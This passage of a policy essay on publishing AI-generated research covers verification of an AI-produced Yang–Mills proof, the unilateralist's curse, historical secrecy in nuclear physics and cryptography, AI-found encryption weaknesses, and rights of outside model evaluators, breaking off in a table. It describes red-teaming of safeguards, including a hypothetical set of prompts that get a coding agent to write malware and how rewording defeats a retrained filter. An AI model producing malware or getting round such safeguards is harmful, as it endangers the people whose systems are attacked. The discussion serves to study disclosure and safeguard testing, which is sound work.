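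Douglas and colleagues said in a statement on 3 November that the committee's first task was to compare the definitions in the Lean code with the standard ones. A week later they said they were satisfied and published the roughly one million lines of code. They withheld the prose proof, which they did "not claim to fully understand", according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Within hours, other groups were using AI agents to derive explanations from the code and publishing them.

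After that, withholding the prose achieved very little. The outsiders' explanations may differ from OpenAI's manuscript, as the Navier–Stokes paper differed from its Lean proof, but an explanation derived from the code at least starts from the argument the computer checked.

On 25 November the committee released everything it had, labelling each item as unassessed. It still thought checking first had been worthwhile. The theorem OpenAI had offered as a test of its claim was initially too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. It also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction. (The proof builds on techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, a member of AGMAI, told The Economist that ten Balabans would have finished the job by the 1990s.)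 The committee argued for a short, fixed delay in such cases, like the few days moderators take at arXiv, the main preprint server for mathematics and physics. But it conceded that the people who apply a delay should not also set the policy.

A commenter on *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, the Columbia blog's response, pointed out a flaw in this comparison. ArXiv's moderators hold back the whole paper, whereas here the public had the headline for a month without the proof. During that month, outsiders could not properly examine OpenAI's claim that its work included a "unified completion of the Standard Model". When the material came out, the blog's author noted that the theory has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs. The author also disputes that the Yang–Mills proof solves half of the prize problem. The official description excludes a proof that only shows some limit exists,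 unless other arguments establish the limit's properties. Witten, who helped write that description, still calls the proof a very important milestone.

The committee's findings are a good reason to check a result before announcing it, but not to hide the proof afterwards. A norm could let a laboratory give reviewers two or three weeks, provided the laboratory says nothing in public until the material is available to everyone. If word leaks, as it did before the Navier–Stokes announcement, the laboratory should publish what it has and mark it as unchecked.

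### Limits on submissions

A preprint server that receives too many manuscripts can limit how many each person may submit. With a limit of two a month, a single OpenAI employee would need 30 years to submit 722 manuscripts, so one person could not overwhelm the server.

But this kind of limit applies to each submitter and doesn't cap the total, so 361 employees could submit the whole batch in a month. Authors can also use Hexagon, a new archive founded in response to AI, which accepts work that contributors cannot or would rather not post on arXiv.

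### Which remedies keep up with output

Formal proofs save the most checking, but they leave some human work on every result. Suppose a specialist needs 40 hours to check a main result without a formal proof, and ten hours to compare the announcement and the paper with the code when there is one. At 1,600 working hours a year, the checking would take:

| Main results with a formal proof | 372 results | 3,720 results |
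|---|---|---|
| None | 9 person-years | 93 person-years |
| 42 per cent | 6 | 64 |
| All | 2 | 23 |

The hours are guesses. If they are right, ten times as much output would take people longer to check, even with a formal proof for every result, than the original batch would with none. The same is true whenever a formal proof saves less than nine-tenths of the checking time.

Requiring formal proofs still becomes more practical as AI improves, because AI systems can write them. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the start-up used AI agents to turn the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages, into some 16 million lines of Lean. Such shared libraries may also reduce the ten hours, because readers can concentrate on a theorem's statement when many people have already examined the definitions it uses. An absolute requirement would have held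 back more than half of October's main results, so AGMAI's exception for unacceptable delays is sensible as long as the laboratory states clearly what remains unchecked.

Upload quotas become less effective as AI lets more people reach the limit. A quota on requests for human review would remain effective for longer. For example, a journal could ask a laboratory to choose ten results from a batch for full review and leave the rest in a repository, so that the laboratory has to decide which results matter.

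A laboratory can easily publish its prompts and computing costs at any scale, but outsiders can't rerun a prompt on an unreleased model. When one short prompt produces hundreds of results, readers also learn little about each result from the prompt. Reporting the number of failed attempts becomes more useful as output grows, because a laboratory that tries more problems has more chances to publish something wrong.

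Paying people to explain results can keep pace with AI output only if the money goes to selected results. Training a specialist takes years, so doubling the budget will not quickly double the number of people who can explain a proof in an obscure field. AI systems can draft explanations, so the money may be better spent on people who can tell which drafts are right. AGMAI's proposal to send funds through existing nonprofits matters because a company would be tempted to pay for explanations of its most impressive results, which may not be the ones mathematicians most want to understand.

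The case for equal access to the material gets stronger, as the Yang–Mills code showed, because a single outsider with capable agents can now do checking that once needed a team. But the benefit goes mainly to those who can pay for good models. A laboratory that cannot yet release its own model could at least give independent checkers some computing time on it.

### AI-written research about AI

AI research has no equivalent of Lean for checking most of its claims. Someone can rerun an experiment's code and get the same score, which roughly meets the second of the three conditions. A person still has to judge whether the score measures what the abstract claims, and whether the paper describes the experiment the code runs. Rerunning a large training experiment is also far more expensive than rechecking a proof.

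The count of failed attempts matters even more in this field. Suppose an AI system tests 4,000 changes to a training method, none of which has any effect, and writes a paper on each one that passes the usual 5 per cent test for statistical significance. It will write about 200 papers reporting improvements. Each could have working code and an honest account of its own experiment, and all would be wrong. A conference that accepts AI-written papers should therefore require a log of every experiment in the search, including failures, and ask for the best ones to be rerun on data the system has not used.

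AGMAI's principle of releasing results as soon as possible carries over less well to AI research, because it depends on the results being harmless. A large batch of AI research might include a new way round a model's safeguards among hundreds of minor improvements. Even in mathematics there are exceptions, such as the result on lattice cryptography among OpenAI's ten in August. Spending ten minutes on each of 722 manuscripts would take one reviewer about three working weeks, and ten minutes is hardly enough to recognise a dangerous method. A laboratory could have an AI system sort the batch first and send anything doubtful to specialists. It should also have people read a random sample of what the system passed, to find out what the system misses.

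## Settling who decides: authors, companies, conferences and governments

If one of those specialists finds a dangerous method in the batch, somebody needs the authority to hold it back. That could be the people who ran the system, their company, a conference or a government. Several of them may be able to release the same result, and the outcome can be bad even if each judges carefully.

### The unilateralist's curse

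Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) described the problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose several well-meaning groups have the same result, any of them can publish it, and each estimates for itself whether publishing would do more good than harm. Some estimates will be too optimistic, and it takes only one group to publish, so the most optimistic group in effect decides for everyone. That group is also the most likely to have underestimated the harm.

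If each of n groups has a chance p of wrongly publishing something harmful, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If ten groups each have a 5 per cent chance of making an error, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. For 50 groups it is 92 per cent. Better AI puts the same result within reach of more groups, so the risk rises even if nobody becomes more careless. To keep the risk at 40 per cent with 50 groups, each would have to reduce its error rate to 1 per cent.

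Requiring everyone's consent creates the opposite problem, because one overcautious party can then block a useful publication. If ten parties each have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly objecting, they will block a harmless result 40 per cent of the time. Rules between these extremes do much better:

| Groups out of ten that must favour publishing | Chance of releasing a harmful result | Chance of blocking a harmless one |
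|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Almost zero |
| 2 | 9% | Almost zero |
| 3 | 1% | Almost zero |
| 5 | Below 0.01% | Below 0.01% |
| 8 | Almost zero | 1% |
| 9 | Almost zero | 9% |
| 10 | Almost zero | 40% |

In theory, a single second opinion removes most of the danger, but this assumes that laboratories judge independently. In practice their judgements are less independent, and a second opinion that overlooks the same risk helps little. Rivals also can't easily consult each other without revealing what they have found.

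A group that cannot consult the others can still consider why none of them has published a result. If it was easy to find, others may have found it and decided not to publish it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg admit that deferring to such decisions as a general rule could hold back progress, much of which has come from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries would have stopped.

### Authors and their institutions

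In *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), the Partnership on AI divided responsibility among three groups and gave each two recommendations. Researchers should report additional information in their papers and make it normal to discuss the consequences of their work. Research leaders should review those consequences earlier in a project and commend people who identify harmful ones. Conferences and journals should include consequences in peer review and set up a separate process for papers that raise particular risks.

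Authors know the method best and can decide quickly. They usually know less about who might misuse it, and their careers depend on publishing. Careful authors can also run into conference or funding rules that require disclosure. On its project page, the Partnership on AI describes a hypothetical team that withholds risky training data and has its paper rejected because the conference requires all data to be public. In another example, a team discovers a danger halfway through a project, but its grant requires it to publish everything. Funders and conferences could fix both problems by adding a sentence to their rules that allows exceptions after a risk review.

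An institution can bring in people with other kinds of expertise, and its decision covers all its researchers. But institutional review causes delay, and researchers will avoid a process that is too cumbersome, so the Partnership suggests identifying low-risk work quickly and reserving careful review for the rest. It also worries about small organisations that cannot afford a review board. As one remedy, it proposes a shared pool of security specialists, social scientists and others who would advise under confidentiality agreements. This would give small laboratories a second opinion, which the table shows is very valuable.

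Commending researchers who report dangers is harder to make effective. A public thank-you is unlikely to make up for a missing publication when a young researcher applies for a job. The Partnership notes that researchers had no way to register an insight without publishing it in full. A dated, confidential record with a trusted body would help, because researchers could later prove they had the insight first.

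### Conferences

In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, tried giving authors more responsibility by requiring every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, good and bad. Authors could instead write that this did not apply to them.

Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read a sample of the statements for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*. The statements covered subjects from privacy to jobs and the environment, but varied greatly in how specific they were and how much uncertainty they expressed. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2022) collected the statements from all the accepted papers for *AI Ethics Statements* and concluded that authors had needed clearer guidance and better incentives. Authors have a reason to keep their statements bland, because describing a serious danger gives reviewers grounds to object.

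Gupta, Lanteigne and Heath (2020), in *Publication Norms for Responsible AI*, had warned that the statements could become an "ethics stamp" on poorly conceived research. They wanted authors to think about impact before starting a project, when doing so could still change what they did. The 2024 template for another conference, ICML, came close to providing such a stamp with a ready-made sentence saying that the work had many possible consequences and that none needed highlighting.

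NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist in 2021. In the 2025 version, authors answered each question with yes, no or not applicable and gave a short justification. One question covered whether the paper discussed positive and negative effects on society, and another covered safeguards for releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse. NeurIPS rejected papers submitted without the checklist, but it generally did not reject papers because their authors declined to share code. This avoids the Partnership's problem with withheld data.

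The checklist suits a publication norm better than the essay did, because its question about safeguards concerns a decision the authors still have to make. But a conference can do little to contain a dangerous result. Many authors post their papers publicly before or during review, and a company can post work on its own website without going through a conference. NeurIPS also takes about four months to decide, and at the current pace, the time horizon of the best AI systems doubles in that time.

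Conferences have more influence over what authors consider normal. Gupta and colleagues suggested keeping a record of papers rejected because of their risks, along with the authors' field and institution. If a conference published the totals, outsiders could see whether it was treating some groups more strictly than others.

### Companies

A company can stop a disclosure before anyone outside knows about it, and its staff understand the work, but it also has the strongest commercial reasons to decide wrongly.

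Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris of the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Current and former staff described a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and said authors had to convince several colleagues before publishing a paper. Some said the company was reluctant to release work that helped competitors or made its Gemini models look bad. One said the company had blocked a paper about weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security flaws.

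A six-month embargo could be a sensible precaution if people outside the company used the time to prepare a defence. The staff's account suggests that this one mainly protected the company's lead. The Partnership on AI had listed the use of social responsibility as cover for protecting intellectual property among the ways a norm could go wrong. Its list of distorting incentives also includes some that favour openness, such as the market power a company can gain by giving away software that everyone then builds on.

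Commercial secrecy is legitimate, and few people expect a company to publish everything. The trouble comes when nobody can tell which reason applied. A company could record "safety" or "commercial" against every paper it holds back, and let an outside reviewer read a sample of the safety cases. A paper showing that its own product is less safe than a rival's should almost never be in either category. (Outside evaluators with their own right to publish limit the company's control over such findings.)

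### Governments

Nuclear physicists tried to organise secrecy themselves before any government imposed it, as Spencer Weart recounts in *Scientists with a Secret* (1976). In February 1939, weeks after news of nuclear fission reached America, Leo Szilard asked colleagues to keep quiet about whether splitting uranium released neutrons, which would make a chain reaction possible. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed, and British journals seemed willing to cooperate, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused. In March it reported that neutrons were released, and in April it estimated how many. The Americans then published as well. Within days of the April paper, German physicists had written to their government about the possibilities.

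This is a clear example of the unilateralist's curse, although Joliot's group had a reasonable case, since some of the news had already appeared in the press. A second attempt went better. In 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit organised a committee to check papers on fission for American journals. Authors could keep their original submission dates and publish after the war. The system was incomplete, and a paper on element 93, a step towards plutonium, appeared that June and drew a British complaint.

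Fermi's measurements showing that pure graphite could be used in a reactor stayed secret. German physicists got a worse result from their own graphite and relied on heavy water, which was scarce, though historians disagree about how much this held them back. Secrecy also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who noticed in 1942 that Western journals had stopped printing work on fission and warned Stalin that the Americans were probably building a bomb.

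Breit's committee worked because a few journals published nearly all the relevant American research and the authors wanted it to work. Cryptography around 1980 had neither advantage. Bobby Inman, then director of the National Security Agency (NSA), argued that open research on codes could damage national security. In 1981, a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that authors voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. Some did, but most researchers kept publishing without NSA review, and the system fell out of use.

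In 1989 Xerox held back a paper on new ciphers by its researcher Ralph Merkle after the NSA objected. Somebody passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online, apparently against Merkle's wishes. Any resulting harm is hard to find. Open research also produced much of the cryptography that now protects online shopping and banking, so a stricter system might have prevented much good.

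But one secret from the period lasted. Don Coppersmith of IBM revealed in 1994 that the designers of DES, an American encryption standard, had known since 1974 about a powerful attack called differential cryptanalysis. They had made DES resistant to it and, after consulting the NSA, did not disclose how. Other people designed ciphers that were vulnerable to the attack before Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it around 1990.

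This secret was useful to the NSA because the agency both breaks codes and helps protect them. The US National Academies describe the same division within the intelligence agencies, which advise on encryption standards and also collect information about foreign governments. An agency with both jobs may want a weakness fixed at home but left unfixed abroad, which is difficult when everyone uses the same standard.

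Political motives can distort a government's decisions too. In October 2024, about 40 researchers found 139 new ways to get round the safeguards of AI systems in an exercise run under a programme of NIST, the US standards agency. NIST never published the report on the exercise. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, people familiar with the matter said officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration.

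### Anthropic's lattice papers

All these problems returned in late 2026, when AI systems became good at breaking cryptography. Anthropic had set a precedent in July with an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* explains that the company told HAWK's designers in June, gave the US government and companies advance copies, and published the attack after the designers had had time to study it. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*.

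Secrecy would not have lasted long in that case. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that another team, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6, had independently attacked HAWK by a different mathematical route. Differential cryptanalysis had stayed secret for 16 years, but very few people could have found it then.

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which hides data in many-dimensional mathematical grids. NIST chose two lattice schemes, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, as standards because even a quantum computer should be unable to break them. One of the papers describes a quantum attack that is faster than earlier methods only for keys far larger than anyone uses. The other three increased Anthropic's confidence in a different kind of lattice scheme. Anthropic had shown drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government. In a statement reproduced in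 ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), the company said it was publishing the full papers and proofs so that others could test the work and find its limits.

The new Cryptography Incident Review Group published an assessment the same day. Its 21 members serve in a personal capacity and advise on how to disclose a break and whom to tell, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026). The group found that the attack would need vastly more computation than existing methods, but expected improvements. It also advised continuing the move to the new standards, combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, and asking NIST for more variety, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*.

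The panel had more expertise than any conference or government office could easily assemble at short notice, but one member, Vadim Lyubashevsky, had an interest in the outcome because he works for IBM, which developed the algorithms behind both standards. According to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, Lyubashevsky said that even 2^1000 quantum operations, a 302-digit number, would fall well short of what the attack needs. Because the papers were public, others could check this without relying on IBM or Anthropic. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and NIST reached similar conclusions within days.

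Open publication can also help researchers correct mistakes quickly. In April 2024, Yilei Chen posted what looked like a much more dangerous quantum attack on lattice-based cryptography. Reviewers soon found an error in its ninth step, according to Schneier (2024) in *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis*.

The weak point of the November release was that news of the attack spread beforehand. Researchers heard about it after a mid-month workshop at MIT, and three reviewers spoke anonymously to NPR before publication (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026). On 27 November Scott Aaronson wrote that a major theoretical breakthrough was coming and would not endanger systems in use. Two days later Steve Weis, an Anthropic engineer, posted a link to the panel's website. By midday the post had more than 1.9 million views, and people guessed that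 Anthropic had broken something important, though Weis said the post was not an announcement.

The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that experts blamed the lack of information for needless panic. Some of the panic was avoidable, because a panel whose website appears the weekend before a release looks like a sign that something is wrong, whereas nobody would have noticed a standing panel doing its ordinary work. According to Free Press Journal's *'Not An Anthropic Group'*, the website also didn't explain how the group would choose cases or whether it had any formal authority.

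### The weaknesses that stayed secret

By then Anthropic and OpenAI had also found weaknesses in cryptography in current use. On 2 December the NSA said that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some current systems, and it urged organisations to adopt the new standards quickly. Eight large technology companies supported the call.

OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed the discoveries in a joint statement on 5 December. In recent months, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers, did not affect NIST's new standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also said they were strengthening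 safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop such attacks.

VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the conversations with the government began in the summer and involved Google to a lesser extent. The companies had not broken the encryption in question, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. This alarmed the NSA, partly because China might steal the work.

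A member of the public could check very little of this:

| Question | What people outside could learn by 6 December |
|---|---|
| Is there a real weakness? | Both companies said so, and a British official called the discovery valid |
| Which algorithms have it? | No official answer |
| How serious is it? | No immediate threat, according to both companies and two governments |
| Did two companies really find weaknesses independently? | Only their own statement |
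| When did the government know? | Since the summer, according to VandeHei's reporting |
| Do the companies believe their own warning? | Both promised to move their systems to the new standards by mid-2027 |

The last row provides the best evidence, because moving a large company's systems years early is expensive and outsiders can see some of the change when it happens.

People who knew more filled some gaps with hints. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the security company Cloudflare, said that AI companies had briefed him. When asked what was affected, he said people should assume it was anything using RSA or elliptic curves (quoted in Gongora, *Digital security*). The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a widely used form of RSA. Both statements could be true, because the findings may weaken RSA-2048 without coming close to breaking it, or Prince may have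 been giving cautious advice. An engineer choosing which system to replace first had no way to find out which explanation was right.

Britain learned of the discovery from the American government. CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and that it concerned algorithms in use, but gave no specifics. Countries without such close ties to Washington had only the public statements and the press, although their banks use the same cryptography.

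British politicians argued about it with hardly more information than anyone else. The NCSC kept its 2031 target for moving the most important services and said that 70 per cent of the country's internet traffic was already protected. LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists* reports that the opposition leader, Kemi Badenoch, called 2031 too late. OpenAI and Anthropic had given themselves until the middle of 2027. Either timetable might be right, but voters could not judge between them without knowing how close the weakness was to a practical attack.

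Withholding the methods was still probably correct. Defenders mostly need to replace their old cryptography, and they would do this the same way whatever the weakness is, whereas an attacker needs the details. Whether to name the affected algorithms is harder to judge. Naming them would have helped defenders decide what to fix first, but it would also have shown rival teams where to search, and a rumour had been enough to start OpenAI working on the Navier–Stokes problem.

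### What the NSA asked for

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, adds that the request came before the rumours about Anthropic started. According to heise online's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, the unpublished discovery prompted the request, not the lattice work.

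In their joint statement, the companies neither confirmed the request nor said they had refused it. They cited the Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that week that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They added that American laboratories were not the only ones. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) took this to mean that the tests were continuing. VandeHei could not establish whether every company had paused.

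The request combined confining the work to a small team with pausing it, and a norm should treat these measures separately. Confining the work reduces the chance of a leak or theft while still letting researchers learn how bad the weakness is, but a pause stops them from learning. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a member of the review group, told NPR that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to attack cryptography, because it becomes trustworthy only by surviving attacks. Chris Peikert, another member, wanted laboratories to give academics access to their best models and to report failed attacks as well as successful ones, but under the NSA's plan hardly anyone would hear about the failed attacks.

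Goldwasser's argument is strong against a long pause but weaker against a short one. Adversaries would still make the discovery, but perhaps some months later, and defenders could use those months. A pause also does more good if the main danger is theft of the work from an American company, because there would be less to steal.

The NSA did warn the public, and sooner than the companies had expected, which counts against the suspicion that it wanted to keep the weakness for itself. Outsiders still can't tell why the warning took until December if talks began in the summer. VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models in what resembles a secret regulatory regime. Companies can't plan for rules they don't know, and nobody else can judge whether the government applies such rules fairly.

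### Matching the decision to the decider

Crootof suggested that different institutions may need to assess different kinds of harm, since each has its own strengths. The cases above support letting authors decide on most work alone and involving more people as the possible harm grows and spreads, though few of those people should have a veto.

| Kind of result | Who decides | Who else takes part | Main objection |
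|---|---|---|---|
| No plausible serious misuse | The authors | Their institution checks a random sample | Authors may not recognise a danger |
| Misuse could seriously harm some people | The institution or company | At least one reviewer from outside it | The reviewer may work for a competitor |
| A flaw in one product | The finder, under a published deadline | The product's maker | The deadline may pass before the repair |
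| A weakness in systems that whole countries depend on | The finder and a government agency together | A standing expert panel, and other governments | The agency may want to exploit the weakness |
| A method that could cause mass deaths | A government with legal powers | The same kind of panel, with a right to challenge the decision | Secrecy can hide a bad decision |

Conferences are better suited to setting reporting rules than to deciding whether a dangerous result should be released, because the result is often public before they see it. They can also make sure that an author who withheld something for a good reason can still publish the rest.

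One objection to adding reviewers is that any of them could leak. If each member of a 21-person panel had a 2 per cent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.98^21, or 35 per cent. This is another case of the unilateralist's curse, with reviewers in place of groups. Choosing three members from a larger standing panel would reduce the chance to 6 per cent and still provide several opinions.

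Ideally, the government's part would also go to an agency that doesn't break codes, but that may be impractical. VandeHei describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the best models and handle an encryption crisis. Britain has the same problem because the NCSC is part of GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency. A government could have such an agency do the technical assessment and let the standards body decide when to warn the public, while the panel reads the same evidence.

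No government can decide for everyone. An American order does not bind a laboratory in China or France, and as open-weight models improve, it may cover little of the world's AI capability. This is a reason to tell other governments about a weakness early, despite the risk of leaks, because their companies may find the same weakness and would otherwise decide alone whether to publish it.

Some people will object to giving governments any power to block research, because the NSA's interests influenced its advice on cryptography. But companies have interests too, and a firm that has found a way to cause mass deaths should not decide alone whether to publish it. Government restrictions would be easier to accept if they expired by default. A government could restrict a result on the day it hears of it, but the restriction would lapse after, say, 60 days unless the panel agreed to extend it.

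## Keeping outsiders informed when details are withheld

While a company withholds details of its research, outsiders have to trust that its systems are as safe as it says and that it had a good reason to withhold them. The more it withholds, the less they can check, because the evidence on both points is usually in the withheld material.

In 2025 Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model weeks before publishing any safety results. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* pointed out that during those weeks outsiders could not tell whether Google had tested the model for dangerous abilities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies out of 100 on what they disclose, found that the average had fallen from 58 to 40 in a year. Some of the fall may come from new questions and newly scored companies. Companies often reported test results but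 said little about how they ran the tests.

Withheld material can change the conclusion. Anthropic had published an estimate that its progress had become 1.7 times faster, but the figure rose to 1.9 when METR included data on unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public report understated the acceleration. Readers could not have discovered this from the public report alone.

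### Separating evidence about risk from the recipe

A laboratory can often show how dangerous a system is without explaining how to build it. For example, OpenAI publishes how often its agents complete research tasks and how heavily its staff use them. In October, the median researcher had $2,400 worth of agent use a day at list prices. These figures help outsiders judge how much AI is speeding up AI research, but nobody could train an agent from them. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* compares this to medicine, where drug companies publish trial protocols and side effects but not how they synthesise the drug.

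Explaining a danger without showing others how to reproduce it is harder when the cause of the danger is also the way to reproduce it. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no obstacle likely to stop further progress within a year. Readers would need the evidence about algorithms, computing and data to judge that forecast, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. That analysis would help the public judge how quickly the risk may grow, but it would also show a rival where to invest.

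Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing what drove the speed-up would be commercially damaging and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risk. Both reasons are plausible, but outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic would have redacted as much for safety alone.

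METR reduced the problem by listing which important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. In its text, which uncutnews.ch republished in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together.

### The disclosure ladder

Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University, who wrote *Epistemic Norms*, sets out four levels of disclosure:

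| Level | What the researchers release |
|---|---|
| L0, public | Code, data where the law allows, the tests, overall results and a summary of the uncertainties |
| L1, public with redactions | The same, without the prompts, weights or attack details that would add to someone's capabilities, and with a record of the reasons |
| L2, controlled access | The sensitive material, but only to vetted people who will try to repeat or break the result |
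| L3, delayed release | The existence of the material and the reason for the delay now, and the material itself once the risk falls or a protection exists |

L1 limits the content, L2 the audience and L3 the timing, so the numbering does not rank the levels by openness, and a laboratory can combine them. It usually should, because under L3 alone nobody outside the laboratory can check anything until the delay ends.

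How much a researcher owes depends on what people will do with the claim:

| Tier | Kind of claim | Minimum requirements |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Early ideas | Label conjectures, list uncertainties and declare conflicts of interest |
| T1 | Findings that guide further research | Plan the analysis in advance, report failures and provide what others need to repeat the work |
| T2 | Claims that a method reduces catastrophic or deceptive failures | Add an independent test or replication, a report on attempts to break the method, an audit of uncertainties and a place on the ladder |
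| T3 | Claims that justify deploying a system or a decision by government | Follow the whole code, with any exception for dangerous information documented |

Researchers who want to register a restriction now and release the material later convene a committee that includes the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert. The committee must record who could misuse the material, how likely and how harmful misuse would be, whether a milder restriction would be enough, which restriction level applies and when to reconsider the decision. It should not approve the restriction if any of these is missing. A public log then lists the restriction level, the kinds of material withheld, the review date and the names of the members who signed. Anyone can challenge the decision, and at least half the members of the committee that hears the challenge must be new.

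No one has to release anything on the review date, so a committee could keep renewing a restriction. Naming the committee's members makes them accountable, but if the secret is very dangerous, it also shows an adversary whom to threaten, as Gidney feared when Google announced its quantum circuits. The scheme also covers only research that includes safety claims. A company that withholds a new capability and makes no claims about its safety would have nothing to register, so a general publication norm needs to extend the log to such results.

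Nobody has yet tried the code in practice. None of the ten alignment papers in Navaie's pilot cited an independent test of its main claim, which is some evidence that the code is needed. But the sample is small, and Navaie classified the papers alone.

### One result on the ladder

Suppose a laboratory finds a set of prompts that get its coding agent to write malware. The prompts work in 760 of 2,000 attempts (38 per cent). After the laboratory retrains the safeguard, they work in 20 of 2,000 (1 per cent). The laboratory wants to cite this result when it launches the agent, so the result is a T3 claim.

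At L0, the developer publishes the test's design, both success rates and a list of what it did not test. At L1, it adds six transcripts with the decisive wording removed. At L2, it gives all the prompts to two outside testers and to four other developers whose models may have the same weakness. At L3, it registers the prompts on the first day and schedules a review for six months later.

The testers reword the prompts and succeed in 120 of 2,000 attempts, or 6 per cent. The laboratory had trained its safeguard on the same wording it used in its test, so its figure of 1 per cent was accurate but misleading. The laboratory corrects the figure before the launch. The testers found the problem without anyone publishing the prompts, whereas someone reading only the L0 material might never have noticed it.

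At the six-month review, the laboratory asks an AI agent to fill in the missing wording in the transcripts. If the agent succeeds, the laboratory can release the prompts once it has checked that the other developers have fixed their models. If the agent fails and two developers are still working on a fix, the laboratory could reasonably withhold the prompts for longer.

### What evaluators may publish

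Controlled access helps the public only if the people with access can report what they find. In METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude, confidentiality agreements gave it no right to disclose its findings outside the companies, as *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains. METR asked people not to call the work an audit.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". These promises concerned embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with staff-like access. But two people told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still privately seeking strict editorial control. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals, and one idea under discussion was to have employees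 watch the evaluators work.

Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications, while new evaluators would need its approval at first. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports.

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require redactions in narrow categories set beforehand, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports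 that evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish without approval, while those in the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, let OpenAI redact confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but OpenAI can't redact information merely because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication, according to its "Our first phase of embedded assessments" (November 2026).

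| Arrangement | What the company can redact | Can it delay publication? | Do readers learn of cuts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's early pilots | Everything | Yes, indefinitely | No |
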